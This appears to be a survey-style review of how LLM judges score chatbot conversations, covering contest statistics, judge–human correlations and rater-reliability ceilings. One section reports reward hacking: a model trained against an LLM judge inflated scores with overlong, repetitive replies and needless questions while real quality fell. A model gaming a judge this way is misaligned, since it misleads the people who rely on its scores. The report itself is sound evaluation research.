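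This prompt collects all ten scores in one answer. Making a separate call for each quality costs more. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, tried both and kept the separate calls because the judge's explanations were easier to follow and the system easier to debug. Some developers also add rated examples or describe what each score means. G-Eval, a prompting method from 2023, has the model work through evaluation steps before it gives a score.

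Meshkov (2026) warns in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* that adding "be very strict" to a judge's prompt can lower scores by two to four points on a ten-point scale, and that it does so unevenly, so some good answers lose points too and the ranking can change.

A judge that answers with a single digit gives many replies the same score. G-Eval gets finer scores from the probabilities that the model assigns to each digit before it writes one. It multiplies each possible score s by its probability and adds up the results:

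score = Σ s × P(s)

Suppose a language model rates two replies from 1 to 5. For the first, the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. For the second, they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The most likely rating is 4 both times, but the averages weighted by probability are 3.8 and 4.2, so the second reply ranks higher. If the model's provider doesn't release the probabilities, a developer can have the model rate each reply many times and average the ratings.

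In pairwise choice, the judge reads two replies and picks the better one. This suits a developer choosing between two chatbots, but it doesn't produce a score directly. Ranking a whole dataset means counting how often each item wins, and comparing every pair of 120 conversations takes 7,140 calls, while scoring each conversation once takes 120. The order of the two replies can also decide the winner, as it often did for one of the judges in Garg and colleagues' caregiver study, so careful developers run every pair in both orders.

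### The DSTC12 contest

For DSTC12, undergraduates talked with one of six chatbots for roughly 15 turns on an assigned topic, such as finding an apartment or asking for help with late homework, and then filled in a survey. The test set has 120 of these conversations. Mendonça and colleagues allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, to encourage efficient metrics instead of prompts for the largest commercial models. The results therefore don't show how well larger models judge conversations.

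The contest score was the average of ten Spearman correlations, one per quality, with any minus signs removed. The baseline, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and the prompt described above, won with 0.1681. Mendonça and colleagues ignored the signs because a team might have scored some qualities backwards, but this rule also rewards a judge that ranks conversations in the wrong order. The last row of the table restores the signs.

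| Quality | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.06 | -0.08 | -0.12 |
| Trust | -0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Skill | -0.10 | -0.22 | -0.11 |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Capability | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Non-repetition | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Proactivity | -0.02 | -0.15 | 0.02 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
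| Average, signs ignored | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.136 |
| Average, signs kept | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.090 |

With the signs, the baseline falls to 0.12 and the two teams swap places. The team in the middle column describes its work in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025). The team says it tuned its systems for positive correlations, so its negative results are mistakes, not reversed scales. Another of its entries, a small classifier, shows how misleading ignoring the sign can be, since it averages 0.14 without signs and 0.01 with them. Its correlation for relevance was -0.28, which the team counts as a best-in-group result for the classifier.

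Random scores would also do better than zero under the contest rule, because it ignores the sign of a correlation. With 120 conversations, the correlation between random scores and the students' ratings would typically be about 0.07 above or below zero, so guessing would score about 0.07. The score would be a little higher because some test conversations lack ratings for some qualities. If the signs were kept, guessing would average zero.

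Mendonça and colleagues write that most of the correlations were statistically significant, but only 10 of the 30 in their table are, and one of those is negative. With 120 conversations, a coefficient has to be above about 0.18 or below about -0.18 to be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The baseline's prompt describes skill and talent in nearly the same words, yet their correlations are -0.10 and 0.10, neither reliably different from zero. The contest's ranking is just as uncertain, since the baseline beat Team 1 by 0.018 and each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.09.

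Curiosity and relevance are the qualities closest to engagingness and coherence. Correlations range from 0.01 to 0.37 for curiosity and from 0.07 to 0.23 for relevance. Only the student who had each conversation rated it, so it is impossible to tell how much of a low correlation comes from the judge and how much from noise in a single person's rating.

Elizabeth and colleagues tested three models, several kinds of prompt and several ways of shortening the conversation, such as keeping only the last 40%. They chose the best combination for each quality on part of the development data, but few of these choices performed similarly on the test set. The judge's correlation for trust fell from 0.38 on the development conversations to 0.01 on the test set, while its correlation for curiosity rose from -0.02 to 0.37. Results varied by about 0.09 between models and about 0.12 between excerpts. Chance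 alone would produce differences of that size, since the comparison used at most about 90 conversations for each quality.

They also trained a separate small model for each quality, with 395 million parameters, on the students' ratings and two older collections. For relevance, these models had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings on the development data but -0.10 on the test set. One probable reason for the drop is that the development ratings mixed two scales. Most of the relevance scores lay between 6 and 10, although the scale ran to 100, so a model could do well by recognising which group a conversation belonged to. Averaged over all ten qualities, with negative correlations counted as negative, the small models still had a correlation of 0.126 on the test set, level with a baseline 20 times their size.

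All the metrics in the contest also gave Mistral's conversations high scores compared with those of the other chatbots, but the students ranked it significantly lower. Mendonça and colleagues think this bias is probably why the correlations fell so much between the development data and the test set, which came from different chatbots. Averaging does not remove this kind of bias, so a developer who used these judges to choose among the six chatbots could have picked one that the users liked less.

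### Judges against observers in 2026

Several papers from 2026 compare newer judges with people who read or listened to the conversations. Gandhi and colleagues checked Claude Opus 4.5 against human annotations of 50 samples from DailyDialog. Meshkov compared GPT-4.1-mini's scores on 198 replies from the USR data with the ratings for Maintains Context. In *T1-BENCH*, Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues had six graduates rate 60 conversations in which one language model plays a customer and another handles bookings, such as flights and restaurants. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues generated counselling sessions with language models in both roles and had two raters with clinical psychology backgrounds judge 120 of them. *MultiTalk* replaces one speaker in recordings of real group conversations with a speech model, and compares judges with human scores on 20 samples from each of five models.

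| Study | Judge | Items | Quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 replies | Intentionality | 0.34 |
| | | | Style | 0.35 |
| | | | Similarity in meaning to the real reply | Above 0.5 |
| Meshkov | GPT-4.1-mini | 198 replies | Maintains Context | 0.17 |
| Winata and colleagues | Gemma 4 (26B) | 60 conversations | Coherence | 0.457 |
| | | | Helpfulness | 0.525 |
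| Meng and colleagues | GPT-5-Nano | 120 sessions | Coherence | 0.100 |
| | | | Progress | 0.417 |
| | GLM-5 | 120 sessions | Coherence | 0.157 |
| | | | Progress | 0.504 |
| *MultiTalk* | Gemma 4 (31B) | 100 samples | General quality, including relevance | 0.845 |
| | | | Final combined score | 0.898 |

Gandhi and colleagues call their figures simply correlations. The others are Spearman's.

The judge's capability explains little of the spread in this table. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most capable models, is in the middle, and a much smaller open model has the highest figures. On the same data, stronger models tend to score higher. In *MultiTalk*, Gemma 4 reached 0.898 on the final score and Qwen3.5 reached 0.846. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) reports 0.70 for GPT-5 and 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini on the same 37 conversations. Differences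 between studies come mostly from what people rated and how varied it was.

*MultiTalk*'s high correlation is due in large part to the wide range of quality in its data. The five speech models averaged between 2.5 and 13.2 out of 100, while the real speakers averaged 68.7. Two of the five models hardly worked in Chinese. A judge can agree with people on such data by recognising which attempts failed completely, much as USL-H reached 0.699 on a set that mixed human replies with a weak chatbot's. The final score also averages many separate ratings, which smooths out the judge's errors.

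In *T1-BENCH*, the judge gave 11 of the 12 assistants an average coherence score of at least 4.74 out of 5. Most conversations therefore received nearly perfect scores, and the correlation of 0.457 probably depends on the few that went badly. Ratings of voice conversations can be just as uniform. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), people rated the overall fidelity of 176 out of 209 sessions at 4 or higher, and within that group the correlation between an audio judge's scores and the human ratings was 0.01.

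Meng and colleagues' near-zero results for coherence are harder to dismiss. Their two raters agreed only moderately overall (kappa 0.51), which limits how well any judge could do. But the raters agreed well on adherence to the counselling method (0.79), and the judges still reached only 0.16 and 0.17, so disagreement between raters can't be the main reason for those low results. The judges did best on progress and depth, which cover whether a session moves forward and explores the client's problems. Meng and colleagues conclude that judges can screen for such visible features but miss whether a conversation is authentic or follows the method properly. The gap in coherence between this study and *T1-BENCH* is only just significant (p is about 0.04 for the better of the two judges), and counselling is also a more demanding kind of conversation than booking a table.

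Meshkov's 0.17 reflects his method more than it reflects GPT-4.1-mini. His procedure splits a reply into statements, has the judge decide how well the context supports each one, and combines the verdicts. On 172 news summaries, this gave a correlation of 0.667 with ratings of faithfulness to the article. But USR's raters judged whether a reply was a valid continuation of the conversation, and a good reply often adds something new or asks a question, which leaves nothing to verify. Another popular tool that checks statements in the same way reached 0.171, and a third reached -0.052. Meshkov's paper also gives 0.226 for what appears to be the same test, so the second decimal place means little.

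Gandhi and colleagues' correlation of 0.34 for style comes from only 50 samples, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.56. That interval includes the values above 0.5 that they found for similarity in meaning, so their data don't firmly establish that Claude Opus 4.5 is worse at judging style than meaning. For the two easier qualities, the judge could also check the reply against what the person really said.

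### Other tests from 2026

Two papers from autumn 2026 found that language models can agree with people as well as people agree with each other, though mostly on qualities other than engagingness and coherence. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5 with five human experts on 140 cases from spoken role-play conversations, each judged yes, partly or no. The model matched the majority of the experts in 89.3% of cases, and the experts matched each other in 77% to 88%. In the in-car study, GPT-5's correlation of 0.70 equals the average correlation between two human raters.

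Coherence remains difficult for language models to judge. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) tests a judge on 360 conversations between simulated users and coding assistants. The judge's kappa with human ratings was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence, although it usually put the competing assistants in the right order. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.45 for coherence and 0.09 for naturalness, but neither number means much because they come from 12 practice consultations whose human raters didn't agree beyond chance. In the same study, a judge scoring trainee doctors against a checklist did far better, at 0.82 on the simpler exercises, probably because a checklist leaves less to interpret.

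Agreement between judges and people also varies when they compare whole chatbots. *AnthroDial* (2026) lists everyday-chat scores for six chatbots from human annotators and two judges. The Spearman correlations between the human ranking and the judges' rankings are about 0.93 and 0.90. All three rankings have the same bottom two chatbots, which accounts for much of the agreement. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), the correlation between people and judges across six companion chatbots was only 0.545. The two judges agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.971 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the four human annotators agreed only moderately (0.579). Close agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they agree with people.

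None of these tests had people rate how engaging a conversation was. The closest is *SocialPersona* (2026), in which three annotators rated 30 replies on qualities that included whether each reply engaged with the user's interests. GPT-5.5's scores correlated significantly with theirs on every quality (p < 0.01), which requires a coefficient of at least about 0.46 with 30 items. Engaging with someone's interests is part of holding their attention, but a reply can refer to those interests and still be dull.

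### When the rater is the person who had the conversation

The hardest test for a judge is to predict what the participants thought. In *Evaluating Speech-to-Text × LLM × Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems*, Allbert, Yazdani and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score transcripts of more than 5,000 voice job interviews conducted by an AI system. After the interview, candidates could rate the experience from one to five stars. Most of the judge's scores had a Pearson correlation below 0.11 with these ratings.

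Several features of the study's design could explain this. The judge read a transcript, whereas the candidates heard a voice, waited for its answers and dealt with its misunderstandings. Before the judge received the transcript, a language model had corrected the grammar and the researchers had removed filler words. Candidates may have rated how they thought the interview had gone. Many gave no rating, and those who did gave an average of between 4.3 and 4.5 stars. Allbert and colleagues point to a correlation of 0.53 between the stars and the judge's score for soft skills, but only ten interviews had that score, too few for the correlation to be significant.

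The judge agrees with candidates much more closely when scores are averaged for each system. The interviews ran on five combinations of speech recognition, language model and synthetic voice. The judge's average score for conversational quality and the candidates' average rating rank these systems in the same order, apart from a tie for last place, and the Spearman correlation is 0.97. The average scores range from 8.32 to 8.78 points, and the average ratings from 4.29 to 4.53 stars. Five systems is a small sample, and the company used them at different times, so something besides the software may have changed. Still, a judge that is nearly useless for predicting one candidate's rating may be good enough to choose between versions of the interviewer.

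Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) got much higher figures in a smaller study, *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*. They used transcripts of 25 older adults who each talked in Swedish with a robot for about seven minutes. They translated the transcripts into English and had five language models rate each conversation as if they were the robot, on items such as "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me." The Pearson correlations between the models' ratings and the people's own answers to matching questions were 0.46 to 0.72 for enjoyment, 0.34 to 0.67 for interest and 0.18 to 0.65 for satisfaction. The more capable models generally did better.

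Enjoyment and interest are close to engagingness, so this is some of the best evidence that a judge can detect it from a transcript. The evidence is limited, though, because with 25 people the interval around 0.72 runs from about 0.45 to 0.87, and 0.72 is the result for the best of five models on the best of several questions. The difference from the interviews probably has more to do with the question asked. Whether someone enjoyed a chat shows in what they say, while a star rating covers the whole experience of being interviewed by a machine. The spread of the ratings doesn't explain the difference, because the standard deviation was about one point on a five-point scale in both studies.

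In the robot study, participants rated how strange it felt to talk to the robot, and the researchers reversed these ratings to get a comfort score. All five models' comfort scores correlated negatively with the participants', at -0.44 to -0.67. Lockwood and colleagues think the models confuse engagement with comfort, because a lively conversation reads as comfortable even though the person may find it odd to enjoy talking to a machine. In a later pilot with four people and a different robot, the participants' average strangeness rating was 3.5 out of 5, and the model's was 1.25.

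Accidentally reversing the scale could produce the same result, and one of the researchers' checks fits that explanation. They generated artificial conversations ranging from hostile to happy, and the models rated the happier ones as less strange, with a correlation of -1.0. The researchers treat this as the same failure, but most people would expect this of a sensible rater. The pilot shows that the models underestimate strangeness, but not that they rank people in reverse.

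### Training a chatbot to please a judge

A judge's correlation with human ratings is measured on a particular set of replies, and training can lead a chatbot to write replies unlike them. To predict what a person would say next, Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write the next line of DailyDialog conversations, using another copy of the same model as the judge that scored its replies for reward. They left intentionality and style out of the reward because even Claude Opus 4.5 agreed poorly with people on these. They kept similarity in meaning to the real reply and completeness of information, on which Opus had agreed better with people.

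The judge's scores rose steadily during training, but the replies got worse. After training, the model assigned a lower probability to what people had actually said. In a blind comparison of 100 replies with the real human ones, annotators preferred the untrained model's replies 36.5% of the time, those of a version trained directly on the human replies 47.25% of the time, and those of the version trained on the judge's scores 0% of the time. Letting the model reason before it answered made the problem worse, because it found more ways to get high scores from the judge.

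Researchers call this reward hacking. The model wrote very long replies, repeated details that the other speaker had just mentioned, asked needless questions and put several alternative answers in parentheses. When the researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, new ones appeared.

They had justified the small judge partly by its correlation with Opus, which was above 0.5 on both rewarded qualities. Opus had a correlation above 0.5 with people. These figures don't guarantee that the small judge agrees with people, because if A correlates with B at 0.5 and B with C at 0.5, the correlation between A and C can be anything from -0.5 to 1. The tricks worked less well on Opus, which was too expensive to use for training. A stronger judge may therefore be harder to fool, but Gandhi and colleagues didn't train against one, so their experiment doesn't show how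 long training would take to find ways to fool it.

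## How far noise and disagreement among raters limit the correlation

If different people had rated the same replies, the averages would have been different, and no metric can predict whom the researchers will recruit. Anyone who blames the raters for a low correlation is relying on an argument with these steps:

1. A person's rating of a reply is the reply's true value (the average that many similar people would give it) plus a personal deviation.
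2. Different people's deviations are unrelated to each other and to the metric's scores.
3. Researchers average only a few ratings per reply, so some of the deviation remains in the average.
4. Even a metric that gave every reply its true value would therefore have a correlation below 1 with the averages.
5. A low correlation may therefore come from the ratings and not from the metric.

The argument explains a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 only if the deviations are very large, and researchers can measure how large they are.

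### Reliability and the correlation ceiling

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that would reappear if similar people rated the items again. Let T be the variance of the true values and E the variance of the personal deviations. Averaging k independent deviations divides their variance by k, so the average of k ratings has a reliability of

R_k = T / (T + E/k)

Nobody can observe T and E directly. But if two people rate the same items, the correlation between their ratings estimates R₁, the reliability of a single rating. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the reliability for any number of raters:

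R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

The correlation ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect metric could reach, is √R_k. A perfect metric's scores equal the true values, so their covariance with the average ratings is T, the variance of the true values. Dividing T by the product of the standard deviations of the true values (√T) and the average ratings (√(T/R_k)) gives √R_k.

Suppose single ratings have a reliability of 0.3 and five people rate each reply. The average ratings have a reliability of 1.5/2.2 = 0.68, and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.83. With a single-rating reliability of 0.2 and three raters, the reliability of the averages is 0.43 and the ceiling is 0.65. Raising the ceiling to 0.9 would take about ten raters in the first case and 17 in the second. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of meaning and the brain, single ratings had reliabilities of 0.245 to 0.40, and averages of eight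 ratings had reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.84.

Rater noise limits the correlation to 0.3 only if the reliability of the averaged ratings is as low as 0.09. With five raters per reply, a single rating would then have a reliability of about 0.02, so two people's ratings of the same replies would be almost unrelated. Noise alone therefore rarely explains a correlation below 0.3.

It can still explain part of one, because it lowers the correlation of an imperfect metric in the same proportion:

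observed correlation = correlation with the true values × √R_k

Researchers correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling. A metric with a correlation of 0.25 under a ceiling of 0.65 has an estimated correlation of 0.38 with the true values, which is still weak. If two metrics are compared with the same ratings, the correction doesn't change which one has the higher correlation, because it divides both by the same number.

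These formulas are exact for Pearson's coefficient but only approximate for Spearman's, because a rank isn't a true value plus an independent deviation. If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, Pearson ceilings of 0.83 and 0.65 correspond to Spearman ceilings of 0.81 and 0.64. The difference may be larger when raters have only three options and many replies tie.

### Ceilings for dialogue ratings

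For *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) collected ratings of 400 conversations between people and four chatbots. The raters were 46 students who had held the conversations and three groups who only read them: eight other students, 32 crowdworkers and three chatbot developers. Most conversations got one rating from a group of readers, but some got two, which allowed the researchers to measure agreement among the readers.

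In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), Numaya, Moriya and colleagues had three outsiders rate each of 96 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) reports rater agreement for two collections of conversations with recommendation chatbots.

The table shows the ceilings on correlation implied by agreement figures for interest or engagement. The agreement figures are Spearman correlations or Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, corrects for chance), so they only roughly estimate the reliability of a single rating.

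| Ratings | Agreement between two raters | Ratings per item | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, Topical-Chat | 0.58 | 3 | 0.90 |
| USR, PersonaChat | 0.43 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Recommendation chatbots, CRSArena-Eval | 0.39 | 3 (assumed) | 0.81 |
| Numaya and colleagues, outsiders | Below 0.25 | 3 | Below 0.71 |
| Recommendation chatbots, AB-ReDial | 0.22 | 3 (assumed) | 0.67 |
| Lan and colleagues, one chatbot's everyday replies | 0.17 | 3 | 0.62 |
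| Finch and colleagues, crowdworkers | 0.26 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Finch and colleagues, students who only read | 0.12 | 1 | 0.35 |

Only the last ceiling is close to 0.3. It applies to single ratings from a group that agreed very little, and it is very uncertain because it comes from only 37 conversations with two ratings each. Lan and colleagues' 0.17 wasn't significantly different from zero, so the true ceiling there could also be lower. Noise is most likely to be the main problem with single ratings, and DSTC12 had only one student's rating for each conversation.

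Noise doesn't account for much of the gap between engagingness and coherence either. For relevance, raters of the two recommendation collections agreed at 0.61 and 0.50, which would give ceilings of 0.91 and 0.87 with three raters. These are higher than the ceilings of 0.81 and 0.67 for interest, but the difference is too small to explain a drop in correlation from 0.7 to 0.3.

FED's agreement figures are inflated, so we can't use them to estimate the highest correlation a metric could reach with FED's ratings. For engagingness, that limit is probably at least 0.5, because GPT-3 reached 0.496 and a metric can exceed the limit only by luck. Most other metrics were well below 0.5, so they still had room to improve.

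### Two ways to estimate a ceiling from published ratings

The Spearman-Brown formula works best if every item has the same number of ratings and people disagree by similar amounts on each. According to Cumlin (2026), in *RHO-PERFECT*, many collections of ratings meet neither condition. Cumlin's method, Rho-Perfect, needs neither:

ceiling = √( (V − N) / V )

V is the variance of the items' average ratings. N estimates the noise left in those averages, and is calculated by dividing the variance of each item's individual ratings by the number of ratings, then averaging the results over all items. V includes both this noise and the true differences between items, so V − N estimates the variance due to true differences. If V is 0.5 and each reply has three ratings with a variance of 0.9, N is 0.3 and the ceiling is √(0.2/0.5) = 0.63. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

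The square of Rho-Perfect should equal the correlation between two rounds of ratings by similar people. Cumlin tested this on speech, film and music ratings by splitting the raters into halves. On one speech collection, the predicted correlation between the halves was 0.798 and the actual correlation was 0.801. The prediction was least accurate on the noisiest collection, where it was 0.258 and the actual correlation was 0.297. Even there, the ceiling with only half the raters was about 0.5. In another example, an automatic speech-quality model had a correlation of 0.39 with ratings of badly distorted clips, while the ceiling was 0.70, so noisy ratings weren't the only reason for the low correlation.

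Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derived essentially the same limit and also dealt with datasets that publish only average ratings. They model a rating from 1 to 5 as the result of four weighted coin tosses, with the weight set by the item's true quality. If M is the mean of all the average ratings and each item has k ratings, the expected variance of individual ratings is

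v = k × ( (M − 1)(5 − M) − V ) / (4k − 1)

and N is v/k.

Numaya and colleagues' outsiders gave an average engagingness rating of 3.62, and the conversations' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.75. With three raters, v is 0.83, N is 0.28 and the ceiling is 0.71. The ceiling calculated from the raters' agreement is almost the same, although that method uses different information.

Pieper and Voran found ceilings between 0.86 and 0.99 on 18 speech, image and video tests. All of these tests had items across the full range of quality, so dialogue researchers shouldn't apply these ceilings to their own data. Both methods apply to Pearson's coefficient, and Pieper and Voran leave Spearman's to future work.

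### Why a judge can beat a single person

Researchers also compare a metric with a typical person by computing a leave-one-rater-out correlation. They correlate each rater's scores with the average of everyone else's, then average the results. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) report this correlation alongside the ceiling in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, and note that a model can exceed either one by chance.

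The expected correlation between one rater and the average of k others is √(R₁ × R_k), where R₁ is the reliability of a single rater and R_k is the reliability of the average. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) tests this formula with 80 raters of speaking exams. For fluency, R₁ was 0.371 and R_k was 0.979, so the formula gives 0.60. The measured correlation for one trained rater was 0.62, far below the ceiling of 0.99 for a perfect metric.

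In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had 16 managers rate an AI system's answers to ten business problems on four qualities. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge, had a Spearman correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average, while the average correlation between two managers was 0.158. The first correlation is more than four times the second, but they aren't directly comparable because the first is with an average of the managers' ratings and the second is between individual managers.

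But the 0.158 compares one manager's noisy ratings with another's, while the 0.715 compares the judge with an average in which most of the noise has cancelled out. From an R₁ of 0.158, the formula gives one manager an expected correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, and this is the fair comparison for the judge's 0.715. The judge still does about twice as well, which is possible because its scores don't contain any one manager's personal deviations.

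The result covers only ten answers and doesn't concern conversation. The judge's scores also averaged 3.53 out of 5, compared with the managers' 4.58, a gap that a correlation doesn't measure.

### Consistent raters can measure the wrong thing

Ratings can be reliable, meaning that raters agree, without being valid, meaning that they measure the intended quality. If all the raters favour long replies, that shared preference becomes part of the "true value" in the formulas. The ceiling on the correlation stays high, and a metric that counts words may come close to it.

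Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how large the problem can be, though for summarisation rather than dialogue. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries, and Narayanan compared both panels' ratings with those of a language model, Qwen2.5.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | Reliability of experts' average | Reliability of crowdworkers' average |
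|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Consistency | 0.605 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The first three columns of figures are Pearson correlations. Correcting for noise raises the judge's correlation with the experts on coherence to 0.64, but leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at 0.03. With Qwen2.5 as the judge, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest version to 0.55 for the largest, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never passed 0.053.

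Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't rating at random. Their ratings depended partly on the article and hardly at all on the system that summarized it, while the experts' ratings did separate the systems. Narayanan doesn't conclude that the experts were right. The panels also worked differently, as the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's first scores. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71, but their deviations were no longer independent, so the formulas may overstate their reliability.

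Narayanan checked 13 collections used to validate judges and found that only these summaries had everything needed to compare panels item by item.

The closest evidence on engagingness in dialogue comes from Finch and colleagues' ratings. Agreement between their groups of raters was low, with alphas from 0.16 to 0.42, but so was agreement within groups. Dividing the agreement between two groups by the square root of the product of their internal agreements gives a rough estimate of how closely their ratings would match without noise. For the crowdworkers and the students who only read the conversations, this is 0.16/√(0.26 × 0.12) = 0.91, so noise could explain nearly all of their disagreement. For the developers and crowdworkers it is 0.19/√(0.60 × 0.26) = 0.48, which suggests that developers partly judge engagingness by different standards. The same calculation gives only 0.05 for the coherence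 of the summaries.

These estimates are shaky because each group's internal agreement is based on 25 to 108 conversations. The estimate for the developers and the students who only read is 1.57, which is impossible for a correlation. Finch and colleagues found that the groups compared whole chatbots in similar ways on the 1-to-5 scales, except for the developers, who saw larger differences between the chatbots. The study includes no automatic metric, so it can't show whether a metric's correlation would change from one group to another.

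*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with panels of experts and crowdworkers on 200 real conversations in which one person supports another. The median agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowdworkers agreed less with the experts. This resembles the result for summaries, but the crowdworkers were also less consistent, so noise may explain part of the gap. The ratings cover empathy, not engagingness.

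### Differences in taste

The formulas treat every difference between raters as noise, including real differences in taste. In an example about human-likeness from *GrowLoop* (2026), a chatbot replies to someone whose underground train is delayed in their first week at work. One annotator thought the user only needed reassurance that the delay was a good enough excuse, while another found the reply logical and thorough. Annotators of chatbot conversations interviewed for *MEDAL* (2025) put their few disagreements down to personal opinion.

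Raters also disagree for reasons other than taste. Numaya and colleagues suggest that raters of a 20-utterance conversation may have focused on different parts of it. Some raters are also stricter than others. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), one annotator called 11.9% of the turns natural and another 100%. Rescaling each person's scores, as Ji and colleagues did, can remove differences in strictness but not in taste.

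When raters have different tastes, their average rating can hide their disagreement. Suppose four people rate a football story 1, 1, 5 and 5, and all four rate a bland reply 3. Both replies average 3, so a metric that agrees with the averages must score them equally, although none of the four people did. Asking a thousand people would make the averages more reliable but would not solve this problem.

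A metric that predicted the averages perfectly would have a correlation of √R₁ with one person's ratings, or 0.55 if R₁ is 0.3. To do better, it would need information about that person. The average is a reasonable target for a developer who has to choose one style for everyone, but a poor one for a chatbot that adapts to each user. In one of Numaya and colleagues' conversations, a user who was excited about moving house rated their preference for the conversation 1 out of 5, while the three outsiders gave it 3.67 on average.

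However, published correlations mostly use average ratings, and the ceiling for those averages already includes the effect of raters' differing tastes, because the formulas count them as noise. Taste therefore can't be added to the ceiling as a second explanation for a metric's low correlation. It can make a ceiling of 0.65 more plausible than one of 0.9, but a ceiling of 0.65 already accounts for it.

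Researchers could find out how much disagreement is taste by having the same people rate the same replies twice. Differences between raters that persisted would reflect stable preferences, and differences that changed would be noise. Numaya and colleagues' data provide weak evidence that individual ratings aren't just noise. In conversations about a set topic, users' ratings of engagingness and of their own preference had a Spearman correlation of 0.80. But users answered both questions in one sitting, so a general impression of the conversation may have influenced both answers.

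## What Spearman's coefficient leaves out

Even when human ratings are perfectly reliable, a Spearman correlation can be misleading, because it uses only the order of the items and depends on which items the researchers rank together. Neither a high nor a low correlation by itself shows whether a metric will work for a particular job.

### Inflated scores and unequal gaps

Suppose people rate five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a metric scores them 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5. The order is the same, so the Spearman correlation is 1, although the metric's scores are 1.3 points too high on average. A developer who blocked every reply that scored below 3 would block none, even though people rated two of them below 3. Pearson's coefficient is also 1, because the points lie on a straight line. Detecting this mismatch requires a measure of error, such as the average gap between score and rating.

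Real judges can differ this much. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), one language model played a customer with a set personality while another booked hotels and restaurants. Two LLM judges then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the booking assistant adapted to the customer. For assistants that knew nothing about the personality, Gemma 4's average rating was 1.38 and GPT-5-mini's was 3.06. If the pass mark were 2, these assistants would fail with Gemma 4 as the judge and pass with GPT-5-mini.

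Ranks also leave out how far apart the replies' scores are. For example, five replies might have average human ratings of 1.0, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 4.9, while a metric scores them 1.0, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6. The metric finds the one terrible reply but reverses the order of the four almost equally good ones. Its Spearman correlation with the human ratings is exactly 0, and its Pearson correlation is 0.99. Neither coefficient alone shows that the metric would be excellent for finding terrible replies but worse than guessing for choosing among good ones.

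### Ties

Items with equal ratings share the average of the ranks they would have taken. If raters mark each reply only as good or bad, there are two ranks in all, and a metric with finer scores can't match them perfectly even if it never puts a bad reply above a good one. With a share p of the replies marked good and many replies, the highest possible Spearman correlation is

√(3p(1 − p))

If the metric's ranks are scaled to run from 0 to 1, their standard deviation is 1/√12, the standard deviation of the good-or-bad rating is √(p(1 − p)), and the covariance of the ranks and the rating is p(1 − p)/2. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives the formula. Other coefficients have limits too. The Kendall column uses τ-b, the version that adjusts for ties, and the Pearson column assumes that the metric's scores are bell-shaped.

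| Share of replies marked good (or bad) | Highest Spearman | Highest Pearson | Highest Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
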